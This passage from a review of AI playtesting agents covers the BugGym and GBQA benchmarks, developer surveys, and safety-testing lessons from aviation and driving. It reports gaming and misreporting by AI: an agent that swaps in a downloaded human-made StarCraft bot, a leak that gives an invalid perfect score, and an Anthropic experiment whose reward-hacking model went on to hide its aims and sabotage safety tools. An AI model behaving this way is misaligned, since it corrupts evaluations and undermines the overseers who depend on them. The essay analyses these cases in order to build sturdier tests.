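Another run, with an older DeepSeek model, stopped after 14 milestones, so 12 of the 14 runs succeeded. Astra had no clear advantage at this task, since Gemini 3.8 Flash also finished every time at about a fifteenth of the cost. The harness affected the cost too. All five models used more tokens with OpenAI's Codex than with Hermes Agent, for which the researchers had mainly designed Buddy, though the reasoning settings also differed between some runs.

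In all 14 runs the player's character was invincible and won every fight instantly. Maniar and Banatt skipped combat to save time, reasoning that a Dogwood player can get past any hard fight by gaining experience first. The runs therefore test only exploring, talking and fetching. A monster accidentally given a hundred times too much health would not have slowed any of the runs.

In a separate run with GPT-6 Astra and normal combat, Buddy beat some skeletons and then met several waves of bandits. It faced the second wave with no potions and 42 of its 110 health points, and escaped on the fourth attempt with 5 points left. It then bought a helmet and some throwable poison, hired two allies, and won the rematch with 79 points left. The whole quest took 39 minutes. A designer might conclude that the bandits are too strong for a newcomer, or that the shops and allies work as intended, but one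 run isn't enough to tell which.

### Turning a successful run into a script

A language model is awkward to use for regression tests. Every run costs money, and two runs may take different routes, so a tester cannot easily tell whether the game has changed or the model has just made different choices. Buddy's second loop therefore converts a successful run into a script that needs no model, in the form of a hierarchical task network, a tree that breaks a large task into smaller ones.

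Suppose a quest asks the player to bring a herb to a hermit. On the first run, Buddy may search three villages and question a dozen people before it finds the herb in a cellar. The script leaves all that out. Its main task counts as complete when the game has recorded the quest as finished, and it offers two methods:

- If the player has the herb, walk to the hermit, start a conversation and hand it over.
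- If the player does not have the herb, first carry out the smaller task of fetching one from the cellar.

After each action, the program that runs the script reads the state of the game, starts again from the top of the tree, and finds the first unfinished task with a method that applies. If the hermit has not loaded yet, the check returns "unknown", which the program does not count as success.

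GPT-6 Astra writes the tree from the recording of the successful run and facts in the game's source, such as where characters stand and which quests unlock others. The program then tries the tree in the game. Whenever no method applies, the model receives the blocked task and the latest observations, and repairs that part of the tree. Some early versions failed because they walked to the recorded position of a character who had since moved, or relied on an item being in a particular inventory slot.

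The finished script for a whole game ran in 7.6 minutes, about a third of the time Astra's fastest run took. Maniar and Banatt do not report how many runs they converted or whether any script still worked after the game changed. The missing information about game changes matters more, because upkeep was the most laborious part of EA's scripted tests.

Like any scripted bot, a converted run also won't find a missing wall beside its route.

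Automatic repair could also hide a fault. If a level designer deletes the herb from the cellar by mistake, the script fails, as it should. If a model then repairs the script, it may change the script to buy the same herb from a shop, and the test will pass even though the herb is still missing from the cellar. A studio would do better to have someone look at the failure first.

### Forty-eight planted bugs

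In ordinary play, Buddy found real faults in Dogwood's navigation mesh. One run got stuck between a cart and a large rock, and after several attempts the agent freed itself and continued the quest. To measure bug finding properly, Maniar and Banatt made BugGym, a version of Dogwood with 48 quest scenarios. Each scenario has a clean variant and a variant with one planted bug, which makes 96 trials per model. The planted bugs cover seven types:

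- quests that break each other when the player does both
- irreversible actions, such as destroying an item that a quest needs
- characters or objects that are missing or out of reach
- directions that do not match the task
- balance problems, such as a key item that drops 0.5% of the time when it should drop 50%
- visual faults, such as floating objects
- information that comes too early, such as a quest log that gives away a twist

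Of the 48 bugs, 37 break the game's mechanics or progress, and 11 are design problems.

At the start of a trial, the agent is told who gives the quest and where to begin. It has to complete the quest and report any problem it finds. Each report describes the expected and observed behaviour and notes whether the problem blocks further play. Another language model then judges each report.

Let $N$ be the number of reports after the removal of duplicates within each trial. The judge confirms $N_s$ of them as planted bugs and $N_e$ as real bugs that nobody had planted, rejects $N_f$, and leaves the rest undecided. If the agent has found $D_s$ of the 48 planted bugs, the three main scores are

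$$\text{recall} = \frac{D_s}{48}, \qquad \text{augmented precision} = \frac{N_s + N_e}{N}, \qquad \text{false discovery rate} = \frac{N_f}{N}$$

Recall is the share of planted bugs that the agent found. Augmented precision is the share of its reports that were right, and the false discovery rate is the share that were wrong.

GPT-6 Astra found 31 of the 48 planted bugs, a recall of 64.6%. The judge confirmed 66 of its 67 reports, for an augmented precision of 98.5%. The remaining report was undecided, not rejected, so the false discovery rate is zero. The counts below for the other models are calculated from their published percentages.

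| Model | Planted bugs found | Reports | Confirmed | Rejected | Undecided | Other bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 67 | 66 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31 | 56 | 50 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 | 74 | 71 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 36 | 33 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Counting unplanted bugs, as the augmented measure does, makes a large difference to Astra's precision. Each planted bug appears in only one trial, so 31 of Astra's confirmed reports concern planted bugs. The other 35 concern 11 unplanted bugs, several of which it must have found in more than one trial. Accepting only planted bugs would have put its precision at 46% and penalised it for finding real faults that the researchers had missed.

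The false discovery rate also differs from the false-positive rate, which is the share of faultless cases that raise an alarm. Nobody can calculate the false-positive rate for BugGym, because the supposedly clean quests also contained bugs.

These scores rest on few bugs and one attempt at each. With 31 successes out of 48, the agent's true success rate on bugs like these could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 77%. Astra's lead of five bugs over Sol could easily be luck. It may also reflect the time limit, since Astra and Argon had 45 minutes per trial and Sol and Luna had only 30. Maniar and Banatt present the work as a feasibility demonstration and do not break recall down by type of bug, so a studio cannot tell whether Buddy is better at noticing a missing character or a misleading instruction.

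### Why the GBQA score is lower

*GBQA*, from April 2026, looks similar to the test above but differs in almost everything that affects the score, so the two results can't be compared directly. Its best model, Claude Opus 4.6 in thinking mode, scored lower, with a recall of 48.39%.

| | BugGym | GBQA |
|---|---|---|
| Games | One 3D role-playing game | 30 small web games that AI agents built |
| Task | Complete a given quest and report problems | Explore a whole game to find bugs |
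| Design documents and source code | None | Available for the 48.39% result |
| Limit | 30 or 45 minutes per trial | 500 steps per game for the best score |
| Scoring | A model checks reports against the code and the recording | A model compares reports with a list of known bugs |

No model was run on both tests, so we can't separate the difficulty of the bugs from the ability of the model. Test conditions alone can also change the score considerably. On the same 124 GBQA bugs, Claude Opus 4.6 found 17% with 50 steps and no documents, 35% with 500 steps and no documents, and 48% with 500 steps and the documents. BugGym's agents had no documents, so 35% is the closer comparison to Astra's 64.6%, but the other differences between the tests remain.

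BugGym's task also leads the agent towards the bug, because the planted fault affects the quest it has to complete. One of GBQA's bugs lets a player assemble a key from two fragments when the game is supposed to require three. An agent finds this bug only if it tries to combine the fragments before it has all three, which it has no reason to do if its only goal is to win.

GBQA is biased in the other direction, toward bugs that AI can find, because its candidate bugs came from reports that an AI agent made while other agents were building the games. Three professional testers then checked 378 candidates and rejected 254, which should make a studio cautious about unreviewed reports. GBQA's headline score measures only recall, so it does not penalize wrong reports.

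### Keeping the answers away from the agent

An agent that can write and run code may find ways to score that are easier than playing the game. It could open the quest file and read where the key item is, or find the list of planted bugs and copy it into its reports. *AI Made StarCraft Bot Swaps In Human Made Bot In Tournament* (Kotzer, 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra replacing its own losing program with a strong human-made one it had downloaded. Luo and colleagues mention a source code leak that produced an invalid perfect score on another game benchmark.

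BugGym limits the agent's access so that it has to play the game. The agent's file and code tools cannot reach the game's source, the quest data, the answer key or other runs, and the Python it writes can use only approved files and the gameplay tools. Each trial begins with a new game, separate saved files and an empty notepad. Otherwise, an agent could read its own notes from the planted variant before playing the clean one.

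The game engine's record determines completion, not the agent's claim. When the agent files a report, the harness adds the character's position, the quest's state and the latest screenshot, so the judge does not have to rely on the agent's description.

After the game closes, the harness seals the reports, screenshots and logs. It records a hash of each file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the contents. The judge can read this evidence and the game's code but cannot change either. A report of a planted bug counts only if the evidence shows the bug, so a lucky guess that matches the answer key is not enough. Runs that fail to start do not count as runs without bugs.

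These limits suit measurement, but a studio that only wants to find bugs may prefer to relax some of them. Giving Claude design documents raised its GBQA score by 13 percentage points. Maniar and Banatt likewise suggest giving Buddy a quest's code when the only question is whether a player can complete it. But an agent that knows the real task from the code may never notice that the game's directions are wrong.

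### A judge from the same family

The judge in BugGym is GPT-6.1 Sol, which is also one of the four models under test. Two of the others, Luna and Astra, are also from OpenAI.

This is a concern because language models often favour their own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts on criteria a program could check. Judges could be more than 50% more likely to pass an answer that failed a criterion when the answer was their own. In a coding test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to do so.

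Other studies found milder self-preference. In *GAUGE* (2026), a Claude judge favoured Claude agents by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, but the ranking of the agents hardly depended on the judge. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found no self-preference, though only one of its judges assessed its own work and the test could have missed a small effect.

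BugGym's judge has the answer key, the code and the recording, so its decisions depend less on taste than they would if it were judging a summary. But Gemini 4 Argon, the only model from another company, had the most rejected reports. The judge may have been biased against Argon, or Argon may have made more mistakes. Argon matched Astra's recall, so any bias probably affected precision scores more than recall.

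A studio could find out by having people check a sample of the verdicts. *GBQA* reports such a comparison for its own judge, whose ratings correlated closely with human ones, but Maniar and Banatt do not report one. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias without removing it.

### Faults that the agent works around

Buddy's persistence can hide bugs. A player caught between the cart and the rock might reload an old save or give up, but the agent keeps trying until something works. This is helpful if the agent reports the bug and then tests the rest of the quest, but without a report the studio sees only a completed quest.

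Research on agents that test ordinary apps suggests that this happens often. *GUITester* (2026) describes agents that accept a faulty state as normal and carry on, or notice something odd but assume they made a mistake. The paper attributes this to training that rewards completing tasks over checking whether the software works. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026) adds that the usual benchmarks encourage agents to assume that the environment is correct, because the benchmarks are built on that assumption.

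For example, a player needs two fights on average to get the key item at a 50% drop rate, but 200 at the mistaken rate of 0.5%. Most people would suspect a fault long before the 200th fight. Buddy can write a loop that fights until the item appears, without the tedium a person would feel.

BugGym tells its agents to report problems, which should help, but Astra still missed 17 planted bugs. The published scores do not separate bugs Astra never reached from bugs it encountered but did not report. For most of the 37 functional bugs, a simple program could probably check whether the agent had triggered the fault, much as the researchers did when they put old bugs back into NetEase's games. A harness could also count failed moves and flag any spot where the agent needed many attempts, whether or not the model reported a problem.

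### What the tools skip

To talk to a character, a player walks up, presses a key, reads a menu and clicks on a line. Buddy's conversation tool walks to the character and opens the dialogue, and the model then picks a line by its number. If another window covers that line, a player cannot click it, but Buddy can still choose it. Buddy could easily miss a bug like the one TITAN encountered, where an item froze the game when the player used it through an on-screen button but not when they used it from the inventory.

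Maniar and Banatt acknowledge this trade-off and accept it because the tools make testing cheaper and faster. The harness could also control a mouse and keyboard, but they disabled this for the Dogwood runs. The agents in *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (2026), by contrast, use only the screen image and the same clicks and key presses as a person. All three cleared most levels of the games they tried.

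Screen-based agents are still less reliable than people. Luo and colleagues cite a test on 20 games in which such agents succeeded in 68% to 76% of cases within ten attempts, compared with 92% for people. The agents failed mostly on precise timing and small buttons. A studio could sensibly use tools to check hundreds of quests, and a screen-based agent or a person for a smaller set of tests that covers every menu.

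### Instructions to play like someone else

Hermes Agent can read a file that describes the personality the model should adopt. A tester might tell the agent to attack everyone, avoid fights or collect as much gold as possible. In one Dogwood trial, the instructions were to pursue heroic conquest, and the agent fought the Goblin King. In another, they were to avoid unnecessary conflict, and the game ended in diplomacy. The two agents also took different routes and completed different quests.

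Such instructions are an easy way to reach parts of a game that a single style of play would miss. If the peaceful agent runs out of things to do after an hour, the designers may have neglected players who dislike fighting. But two trials are too few to show how much of the difference came from the instructions, since two runs with the same instructions might also have diverged.

Maniar and Banatt do not claim that the personas faithfully imitate people. A persona prompt contains only what the tester imagines about a type of player, whereas King's agents learned from real players' moves. Luo and colleagues make the same point about a similar tool, and say that claiming to represent players requires comparing the tool's play with recordings of human play.

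Evidence from outside games supports this caution. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared model-simulated customers with people from four countries in tests of shopping assistants. The assistants' success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers understated the assistants' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers also made different mistakes from people, and were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A studio that wants to know how many players will choose diplomacy over fighting the Goblin King needs to watch real players.

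## What game developers say about using these agents

Nearly every case so far comes from the people who built the agent, and teams rarely write up unsuccessful projects. Interviews and surveys of developers partly offset this bias, but the detailed ones include few people and the large ones are mostly about generative AI in general.

### Seventeen interviews in 2020

For *Its Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020) interviewed 17 people who create computer-controlled characters. Seven worked at large studios, four at independent studios and six in industrial research labs. The interviewers, all from Microsoft, asked each person about their work on earlier projects and what had made it difficult. They transcribed more than 21 hours of recordings, labelled the difficulties and grouped the labels into themes.

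Most of these people were building opponents or companions for players rather than playtesting agents. Only the lab researchers used machine learning, and they were making demonstrations for commercial games, not finished products. But anyone who trains an agent to test a game faces many of the same problems.

Seven participants stressed that designers need control over what a character does. One designer at a large studio relied on engineers for almost every change and could do little alone except reorder blocks of behaviour the engineers had written. Reinforcement learning did not solve this. A designer who used it had to set a goal, train the agent, watch the result, adjust the settings and train again. Each round took days because the lab could run only one experiment at a time.

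All the RL engineers complained about training time. One found that an agent was collecting only five samples a second. The agent needed a couple of million samples to learn anything useful, and each million took more than two days. The engineers could not speed up their games, partly because the physics became unreliable at faster speeds, as EA later found with its helicopters. Unfinished games most need testing, but they also had memory leaks and attacks that did not work, which blocked training or limited what an agent could learn.

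Debugging was hard too. Three participants who used RL said they could not tell from graphs of training results how an agent would behave. One had learned to suspect reward hacking when rewards were unusually high. The only reliable check was to play against the agent or watch recordings, which one engineer called tedious.

Participants also disagreed about what counts as good behaviour. Some measured win rates, some wanted characters to act like people, and one designer's main criterion was "Is it fun?" Another participant warned that an agent that copies people without restrictions can become toxic.

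The designer who cared most about fun also said that nothing could replace designers' own playtesting, even at a studio with a large quality assurance (QA) department. QA testers might report a character's unusual behaviour as a bug when the designer intended it. So the test oracle problem, the difficulty of deciding whether a behaviour is correct, also arises between testers and designers, and an agent that reports its findings to the wrong person will not solve it.

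### Twelve developers judge the published methods

The 12 developers surveyed in *Towards Automated Video Game Testing* all regularly tested by hand, and none used scripts or automated playtesting. They read short summaries of seven research methods and answered three questions about each. For five of the methods, the table shows how many developers answered yes.

| Method | Would like to use it | Could fit it into their workflow | Expect it to help testing |
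|---|---|---|---|
| EA's curious agents, which explore a map | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| King's agent, which predicts level difficulty | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| ICARUS, which tries to finish an adventure game quickly | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Wuji | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Pass-rate and churn prediction for *Angry Birds* | 3 | 1 | 1 |

More of the 12 respondents wanted EA's agents than any other method, but no more than four expected to be able to use them, perhaps half of those who wanted them. Their objections were mostly practical. They would have to collect a lot of data, wait for training and build a testing system from scratch, with engineers who cost more than testers. Some called training agents a waste of time and money.

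ICARUS did best on the other two questions. It looks for crashes and points where the player can no longer continue. One respondent would run it on every new version of a game to catch obvious blocking bugs, but thought it would be much less useful for anything else.

Another respondent criticised a method that its developers had tested on planted bugs, saying, "You don't want to find the bugs you already know about". The objection is fair if a team offers no other evidence that its method works.

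Twelve people are too few to represent the industry, and the paper itself treats the survey as a pilot.

### What designers wanted from an agent they could train

EA researchers Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2022) tried to remove the need for specialists. Their paper, *Towards Informed Design and Validation Assistance in Computer Games Using Imitation Learning*, describes a tool that lets a level designer train an agent by playing. The agent copies the designer's route. When the agent goes wrong, the designer takes back the controller and shows it what to do from there. These corrections teach the agent how to recover from its own mistakes, which it could not learn from a perfect demonstration.

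On three test tasks, training took 1 to 13 minutes. RL with a carefully tuned reward took 4 to 14 hours and reached the goal about as often, doing slightly better on two of the tasks. RL with a simpler reward, based only on the distance to the goal, failed completely on those two.

The team then surveyed 16 game and level designers from several studios. The designers judged the tool from examples, including a video, so their answers reflect interest in the idea rather than experience with the tool. Thirteen agreed that automatic checks inside the level editor would be useful. Some of the other published percentages fit 17 or 18 respondents better than 16, so small differences mean little.

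The most informative question asked how important various features were, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Feature | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Exploring beyond the demonstrations to find bugs | 6.81 |
| Coping with variations of the same situation | 6.50 |
| Explaining when and why it failed | 6.50 |
| Imitating different types of player | 5.87 |
| Replicating the demonstrations exactly | 4.56 |
| Giving the designer control | 4.18 |

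Imitation learning is best at copying a route, but the designers rated route copying second to last. One complained that the video did not show a level designer "anything new or unexpected". Another expected busy designers to avoid the tool because demonstrations take time.

Control came last, although it had been a major concern in the 2020 interviews. The difference probably comes from the agent's purpose. Designers want to control how an enemy behaves because players will meet it, but a playtesting agent that does only what the designer had in mind will find few problems.

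### Plans, trials and regular use

In November 2025 Square Enix, the publisher of *Final Fantasy*, announced the most ambitious target, to automate 70% of QA and debugging tasks by the end of 2027 (Outlook Respawn, *Square Enix to Automate 70% of QA With AI by 2027*, 2025). It is developing the technology with a University of Tokyo laboratory, in a joint team of just over ten people (VGC, *Square Enix says it wants generative AI to be doing 70% of its QA and debugging*).

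By the summer of 2026, Square Enix's Takeshi Aramaki had given a presentation with a video of Google's Gemini analysing the game screen, checking the map and moving a character, according to Automaton's *Square Enix debuts AI-powered QA testing platform* (2026). The Japanese government is also subsidising a Square Enix platform, probably the same one, meant to cover everything from designing tests to spotting graphical bugs. The company has started to use Gemini in QA, but the article gives no number of games or bugs, so it is impossible to tell how close Square Enix is to 70%.

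Roblox, an online platform where users make and publish their own games, announced in April 2026 that its playtesting agent was available to them as a beta. According to the company's notice to developers, *Studio Assistant & MCP Playtest Agent* (Roblox, 2026), the agent controls a test character, tries a task such as buying an apple from a shop, and returns "Pass", "Fail", "Inconclusive" or "Error" with a report. It stops after 50 turns, or sooner if it keeps repeating the same action.

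Roblox is unusually open about the agent's weaknesses. It warns that the agent can pass a test even when a person would notice a problem, and that it may fail at driving or difficult combat because it does not react in real time. One user replied that the agent could not select a role from a menu or walk, and eventually teleported itself.

Other users welcomed the agent, and several mainly wanted it to test multiplayer games. In September, Roblox demonstrated a multiplayer test on stage with about 100 computer-controlled characters in a food fight (Takahashi, 2026, *Roblox shows off Playtest Agent for Roblox devs to test games*). A stage demonstration does not show how well such a test finds bugs.

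Capcom, the maker of *Resident Evil*, appears to use its agents regularly. Google Cloud's *How Capcom Is Leading the Way for Enterprise Agentic AI* (2026) reports more than 30,000 hours of automated playtesting a month, equivalent to about 41 agents running day and night. Some agents inspect the screen for visual faults, and others use past data to send test bots to the parts of a game most likely to break. Google sells the technology, however, and the piece does not report how many bugs the agents found or how many false alarms they raised.

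Producer Kohei Shibata said that Team Ninja, the studio behind *Nioh*, uses AI for quality assurance, in an interview covered by Haddick (2026) in *Team Ninja Is Using AI For Quality Assurance*. He did not explain whether the AI plays the games.

### What the industry surveys count

Surveys suggest that generative AI is much more common in game studios than AI testing is. The Game Developers Conference surveyed more than 2,300 people for its *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026). According to The Verge, 36% used generative AI at work, and 22% of those users applied it to testing or debugging. That is about 8% of all respondents, and it includes anyone who asks a chatbot to explain an error message, so the share using an agent that plays the game is probably far smaller.

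A newer GDC survey put the use of generative AI at 40%, Lane (2026) reported in November in *40% of game developers use generative AI according to a new report*. Part of the increase may have come from GDC recruiting more respondents from outside North America and Europe.

*Over 85 Percent Of Japanese Game Developers Are Using AI* (Haddick, 2026) describes two surveys by Japan's games trade association, in which generative AI use was much more common among individual developers than among companies. Of 1,349 individual developers, 85.8% used it. In the survey of member companies, 26 used it and 27 did not, and fewer than 12 used it for QA.

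VGC's *Report finds that 94% of studios use AI* (2026) gives an even higher figure, based on 101 interviews with senior studio leaders, mostly in North America and Europe. Of those leaders, 52% rated how deeply AI was built into their production at 3 out of 10 or lower. The consultancy behind the interviews defines AI broadly enough to include rule-based test automation, so a studio that uses only scripted bots might count.

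### The case for ordinary tests

Sceptics can reasonably ask why anyone needs an agent to test whether a character can buy an apple. An ordinary automated test could give the character ten coins, call the shop's purchase function for a three-coin apple, and check that the character now has an apple and seven coins. It would finish in a fraction of a second and give the same answer every time. If it failed, a programmer could see which condition was false and who had written it. When an agent reports "Pass", somebody may have to read the whole report to find out what it checked.

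One Roblox user similarly said that the suggested tasks did not sound like things a developer would need an agent for. Roblox replied that the agent could help other AI agents find and correct their own mistakes while building a game.

Many studios have not yet tried ordinary automated tests, which are simpler than learned agents. A respondent in *Towards Automated Video Game Testing* wrote, "I have never seen an unit test written in a game". A unit test checks one small piece of code. In the 2020 interviews, an engineer at a large studio favoured large-scale test automation but said other priorities came first when a game was already in trouble. A studio in that position would probably gain more from a few hundred ordinary tests than from a learned agent.

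But ordinary tests also take work. *Towards Automated Video Game Testing* estimates that testing a feature with the Unreal engine's built-in tools doubles the developer's effort. The apple test would pass even if the shop's door were locked. An agent that walks into the shop instead of teleporting could catch that fault.

### Testers' jobs

PC Gamer's *Square Enix aims to have AI doing 70% of its QA work* argues that the company would find it hard to reach the 70% target without laying off most of its testers. Square Enix presents the plan as a way to make QA more efficient and gain a competitive advantage. Aramaki says developers' workload has been growing and AI will let them concentrate on creative work. Shibata says Team Ninja can spend the time it saves on making its games better. These statements include no promise that testers will keep their jobs.

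Automating 70% of tasks doesn't necessarily eliminate 70% of jobs, because agents also create work. Suppose Capcom's agents filed one report for every ten hours of play, an invented rate. Their 30,000 hours of play a month would produce 3,000 reports. At 15 minutes each, checking them would take 750 hours, or nearly five full-time testers. Doing the same testing by hand would take nearly 190. A studio that had never paid for so much testing might keep all its testers and find more bugs, while one that only wanted to save money could cut most of its testers.

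Developers have reason to worry about the second outcome. *GDC 調查：四成遊戲開發者已導入生成式 AI* (林, 2026) reports that 55% of respondents to GDC's November survey thought generative AI was harming the industry, and many cited layoffs. At large studios, 27% of developers felt encouraged or pressured to use it, compared with 9% in independent teams. These figures cover the whole industry. The detailed studies also contain little about what testers think, since Jacob and colleagues interviewed people who build agents and EA surveyed designers.

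Some respondents in the 2022 study feared that AI would replace testers. The paper argued that this would not happen soon, because people can easily spot odd behaviour and judge whether a game is fun. The first reason is now weaker, because language models can report some kinds of odd behaviour, as Buddy did in Dogwood, though they still miss many planted bugs. None of the cases shows that they can judge fun.

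### Who will judge the findings?

If experienced testers leave, a studio loses much of its knowledge of how its games should behave. *A Survey of Video Game Testing* (Politowski, Petrillo and Guéhéneuc, 2021) found that developers relied almost entirely on manual playtesting and testers' experience. The newer systems rely on that experience too. Professional testers helped decide which facts TITAN's language model should receive, and others rejected about two-thirds of the candidate bugs for GBQA.

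Capcom is trying to preserve some of this expertise. New staff can ask an agent how veteran engineers solved similar problems, and the agent searches a database of past work. This should help with faults that resemble old ones, but it is less likely to help when a monster turns slightly too late and the only person who would notice has never written down how it should move.

New testers may also have fewer chances to gain that experience, because people learn what is normal in a game partly by repeating the dull tasks that studios most want to automate. A studio could keep some of that training by having junior testers play a sample of the same quests before they see the agent's reports. Comparing their findings with the agent's would show what the agent had missed, and an experienced tester could use the differences to teach them what counts as a bug.

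## Which lessons hold for AI agents outside games

Five lessons recur in the game cases:

- An agent trained to score well finds gaps in the scoring as well as in the game.
- A repair can break other behaviour, so it needs its own test.
- Whether a task is complete should come from a record that the agent does not control.
- A learned part is easier to supervise when it does one narrow job inside a fixed system.
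- People still have to decide what counts as a violation.

The game papers do not test these five lessons outside games. Whether the lessons hold for aircraft, cars or general language-model agents has to be inferred from separate research, and the answer is not the same for all five.

### Searching for near collisions in the air

The closest equivalent to a playtesting agent outside games is a program that searches a simulator for accidents. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) used one to test ACAS X, a system that detects possible collisions and instructs pilots to climb, descend or hold their course. The US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing ACAS X to replace an older system, TCAS.

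The search controls how the simulated pilots fly, except that they always obey an instruction after a fixed delay, five seconds for the first one. It looks for the most likely way to bring two aircraft within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Likelihood matters because almost any two aircraft can collide if one pilot suddenly dives at the other. The score for one encounter is

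$$G = \sum_t \log p_t + \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the aircraft nearly collide} \\ -d & \text{if they do not} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_t$ measures how likely the pilots' manoeuvres are at second $t$, according to a model based on radar data. $R_E$ is a bonus for a near collision, and $d$ is the shortest distance between the aircraft when they miss. Because a close miss scores better than a wide one, the search can improve before it finds a near collision.

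Suppose one near collision requires three unusual turns, each with a probability of 0.1, and another requires a single dive with a probability of 0.0001. The total log probability is about −6.9 for the turns and −9.2 for the dive, so the search ranks the turns higher.

The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which King once used to play puzzle levels. It chooses the seeds for the simulator's random numbers rather than steering the aircraft directly. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that choosing seeds avoids controlling every part of a complicated simulator.

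The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters among three. Random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

One result was a real fault in the system. Three aircraft received instructions to climb at the same rate, so following them brought the aircraft closer horizontally without separating them vertically. The developers already knew about the fault and were working on it. Similarly, EA's hockey developers recognised six of the exploits their agents found.

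Other near collisions depended on pilots behaving strangely. In some, a pilot flew in the opposite direction to the instruction during the five-second delay. In others, an aircraft flying level suddenly climbed or dived at another just before they passed. Lee and colleagues think such sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicts, because ACAS X also gives pilots an earlier warning about nearby traffic, and the simulator leaves out the effect of that warning. The search had found a gap in the simulator, which would be a bug to fix in a game but here only makes ACAS X look worse than it is.

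### Training traffic to cause crashes

Failures are also rare in driving. An average US driver has about 1.9 crashes per million miles, so a self-driving car can drive a long way without encountering a situation likely to cause a crash. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic to create such situations.

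Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this because nearly all the data came from uneventful driving. The researchers therefore kept only the moments when a crash was possible, discarding 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment. With the remaining data, the same algorithm learned to cause crashes. In one crash, three cars boxed in the car under test.

A crash rate measured in deliberately dangerous traffic overstates the rate on a real road, so the researchers weighted each crash by how likely the same events are in normal driving. If a neighbouring driver cuts in sharply at one opportunity in 10,000 in normal driving, but at one in 10 in the trained traffic, a crash that follows counts as one-thousandth of a crash.

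The table shows how many runs each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

| Test | Runs in ordinary traffic | Runs in trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
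| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

The figures for ordinary traffic on the test tracks are necessarily calculations, since nobody could drive a real car through 25 million tests.

When the agents learned only from their latest behaviour, crashes became much more frequent during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. Crash frequency was therefore a misleading measure of progress. This can happen if the agents concentrate on one kind of crash. Suppose half of all real crashes follow a sharp cut-in and half follow sudden braking. If the agents nearly always cut in, a few thousand runs may produce no braking crashes, and the estimate will then be about half the true rate. Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by collecting the training data with a fixed policy.

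As in games, a search in aviation or driving finds gaps in the check as well as in the system. The researchers could tell the two apart because they had something to compare the results with. Lee and colleagues knew how pilots normally fly, and Feng and colleagues had run 234 million simulated tests in ordinary traffic.

### When cheating spreads beyond the task

Language models also learn to exploit the checks in their training, and the effects can extend beyond the training tasks. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a paper that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, published in November 2025. Researchers trained an experimental model in real coding environments that Anthropic had used to develop Claude. The model learned to cheat on the coding tasks. It then concealed its aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety tools, none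 of which it had been trained to do.

The experiment shows that reward hacking in one kind of task can affect a model's behaviour in others. But the researchers had first given the model information about ways to cheat, so we can't infer from the results how often a model would start cheating without that help.

The game cases show no comparable spread of reward hacking to other behaviour. When Ubisoft's skaters in *Roller Champions* collected the reward for skating on walls, the only effect was that they stopped scoring. A small network that only steers a skater has no other behaviour for the habit to affect. A game team can usually correct the reward and retrain, but a developer of a general model has to check for changes in behaviour unrelated to the task where the cheating began. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes both an evaluation of reward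 hacking and a broader assessment of the models' behaviour.

### Testing a new version against the old one

EA's first fix for its football goalkeeper made the goalkeeper perform worse in another situation. Lee and colleagues searched for this kind of regression in aircraft collision avoidance systems. They ran the new system, ACAS X, and the old one, TCAS, in two copies of the simulator with the same random seeds, and rewarded the search when a near collision occurred with ACAS X but not with TCAS.

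The search began from 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best results from each. It found 28 near collisions that happened only with ACAS X and, when the researchers swapped the systems, 39 that happened only with TCAS. Several of these could come from the same encounter, so it is better to compare the number of separate encounters, which was 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS.

ACAS X was safer than TCAS overall, reducing the risk of a near collision by between 17% and 54% in large sets of simulated encounters. But it gives some warnings later than TCAS, which helps avoid unnecessary alerts. In a few encounters with aircraft climbing or descending very fast, the later warning left too little time, a problem that an average would have hidden.

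The developers could have fixed them by making ACAS X intervene earlier in case a pilot made a sudden manoeuvre, but pilots would then have received more alerts in situations that were not dangerous.

Ordinary software has the same problem. On its engineering blog, Anthropic describes a change to Claude Code, its programming agent, that introduced a bug. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and everyday use within the company. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for a while, and finding its cause took more than a week. In a later check, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not find it.

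Repairs to any learned agent, in games or outside them, therefore need to be tested separately. A fixed set of regression tests, like EA's for the goalkeeper, catches known problems that return. A search that compares the agent before and after the repair can also find new problems. EA could in principle search for shots that the repaired goalkeeper lets in but the earlier version saves.

### When a test reaches the real world

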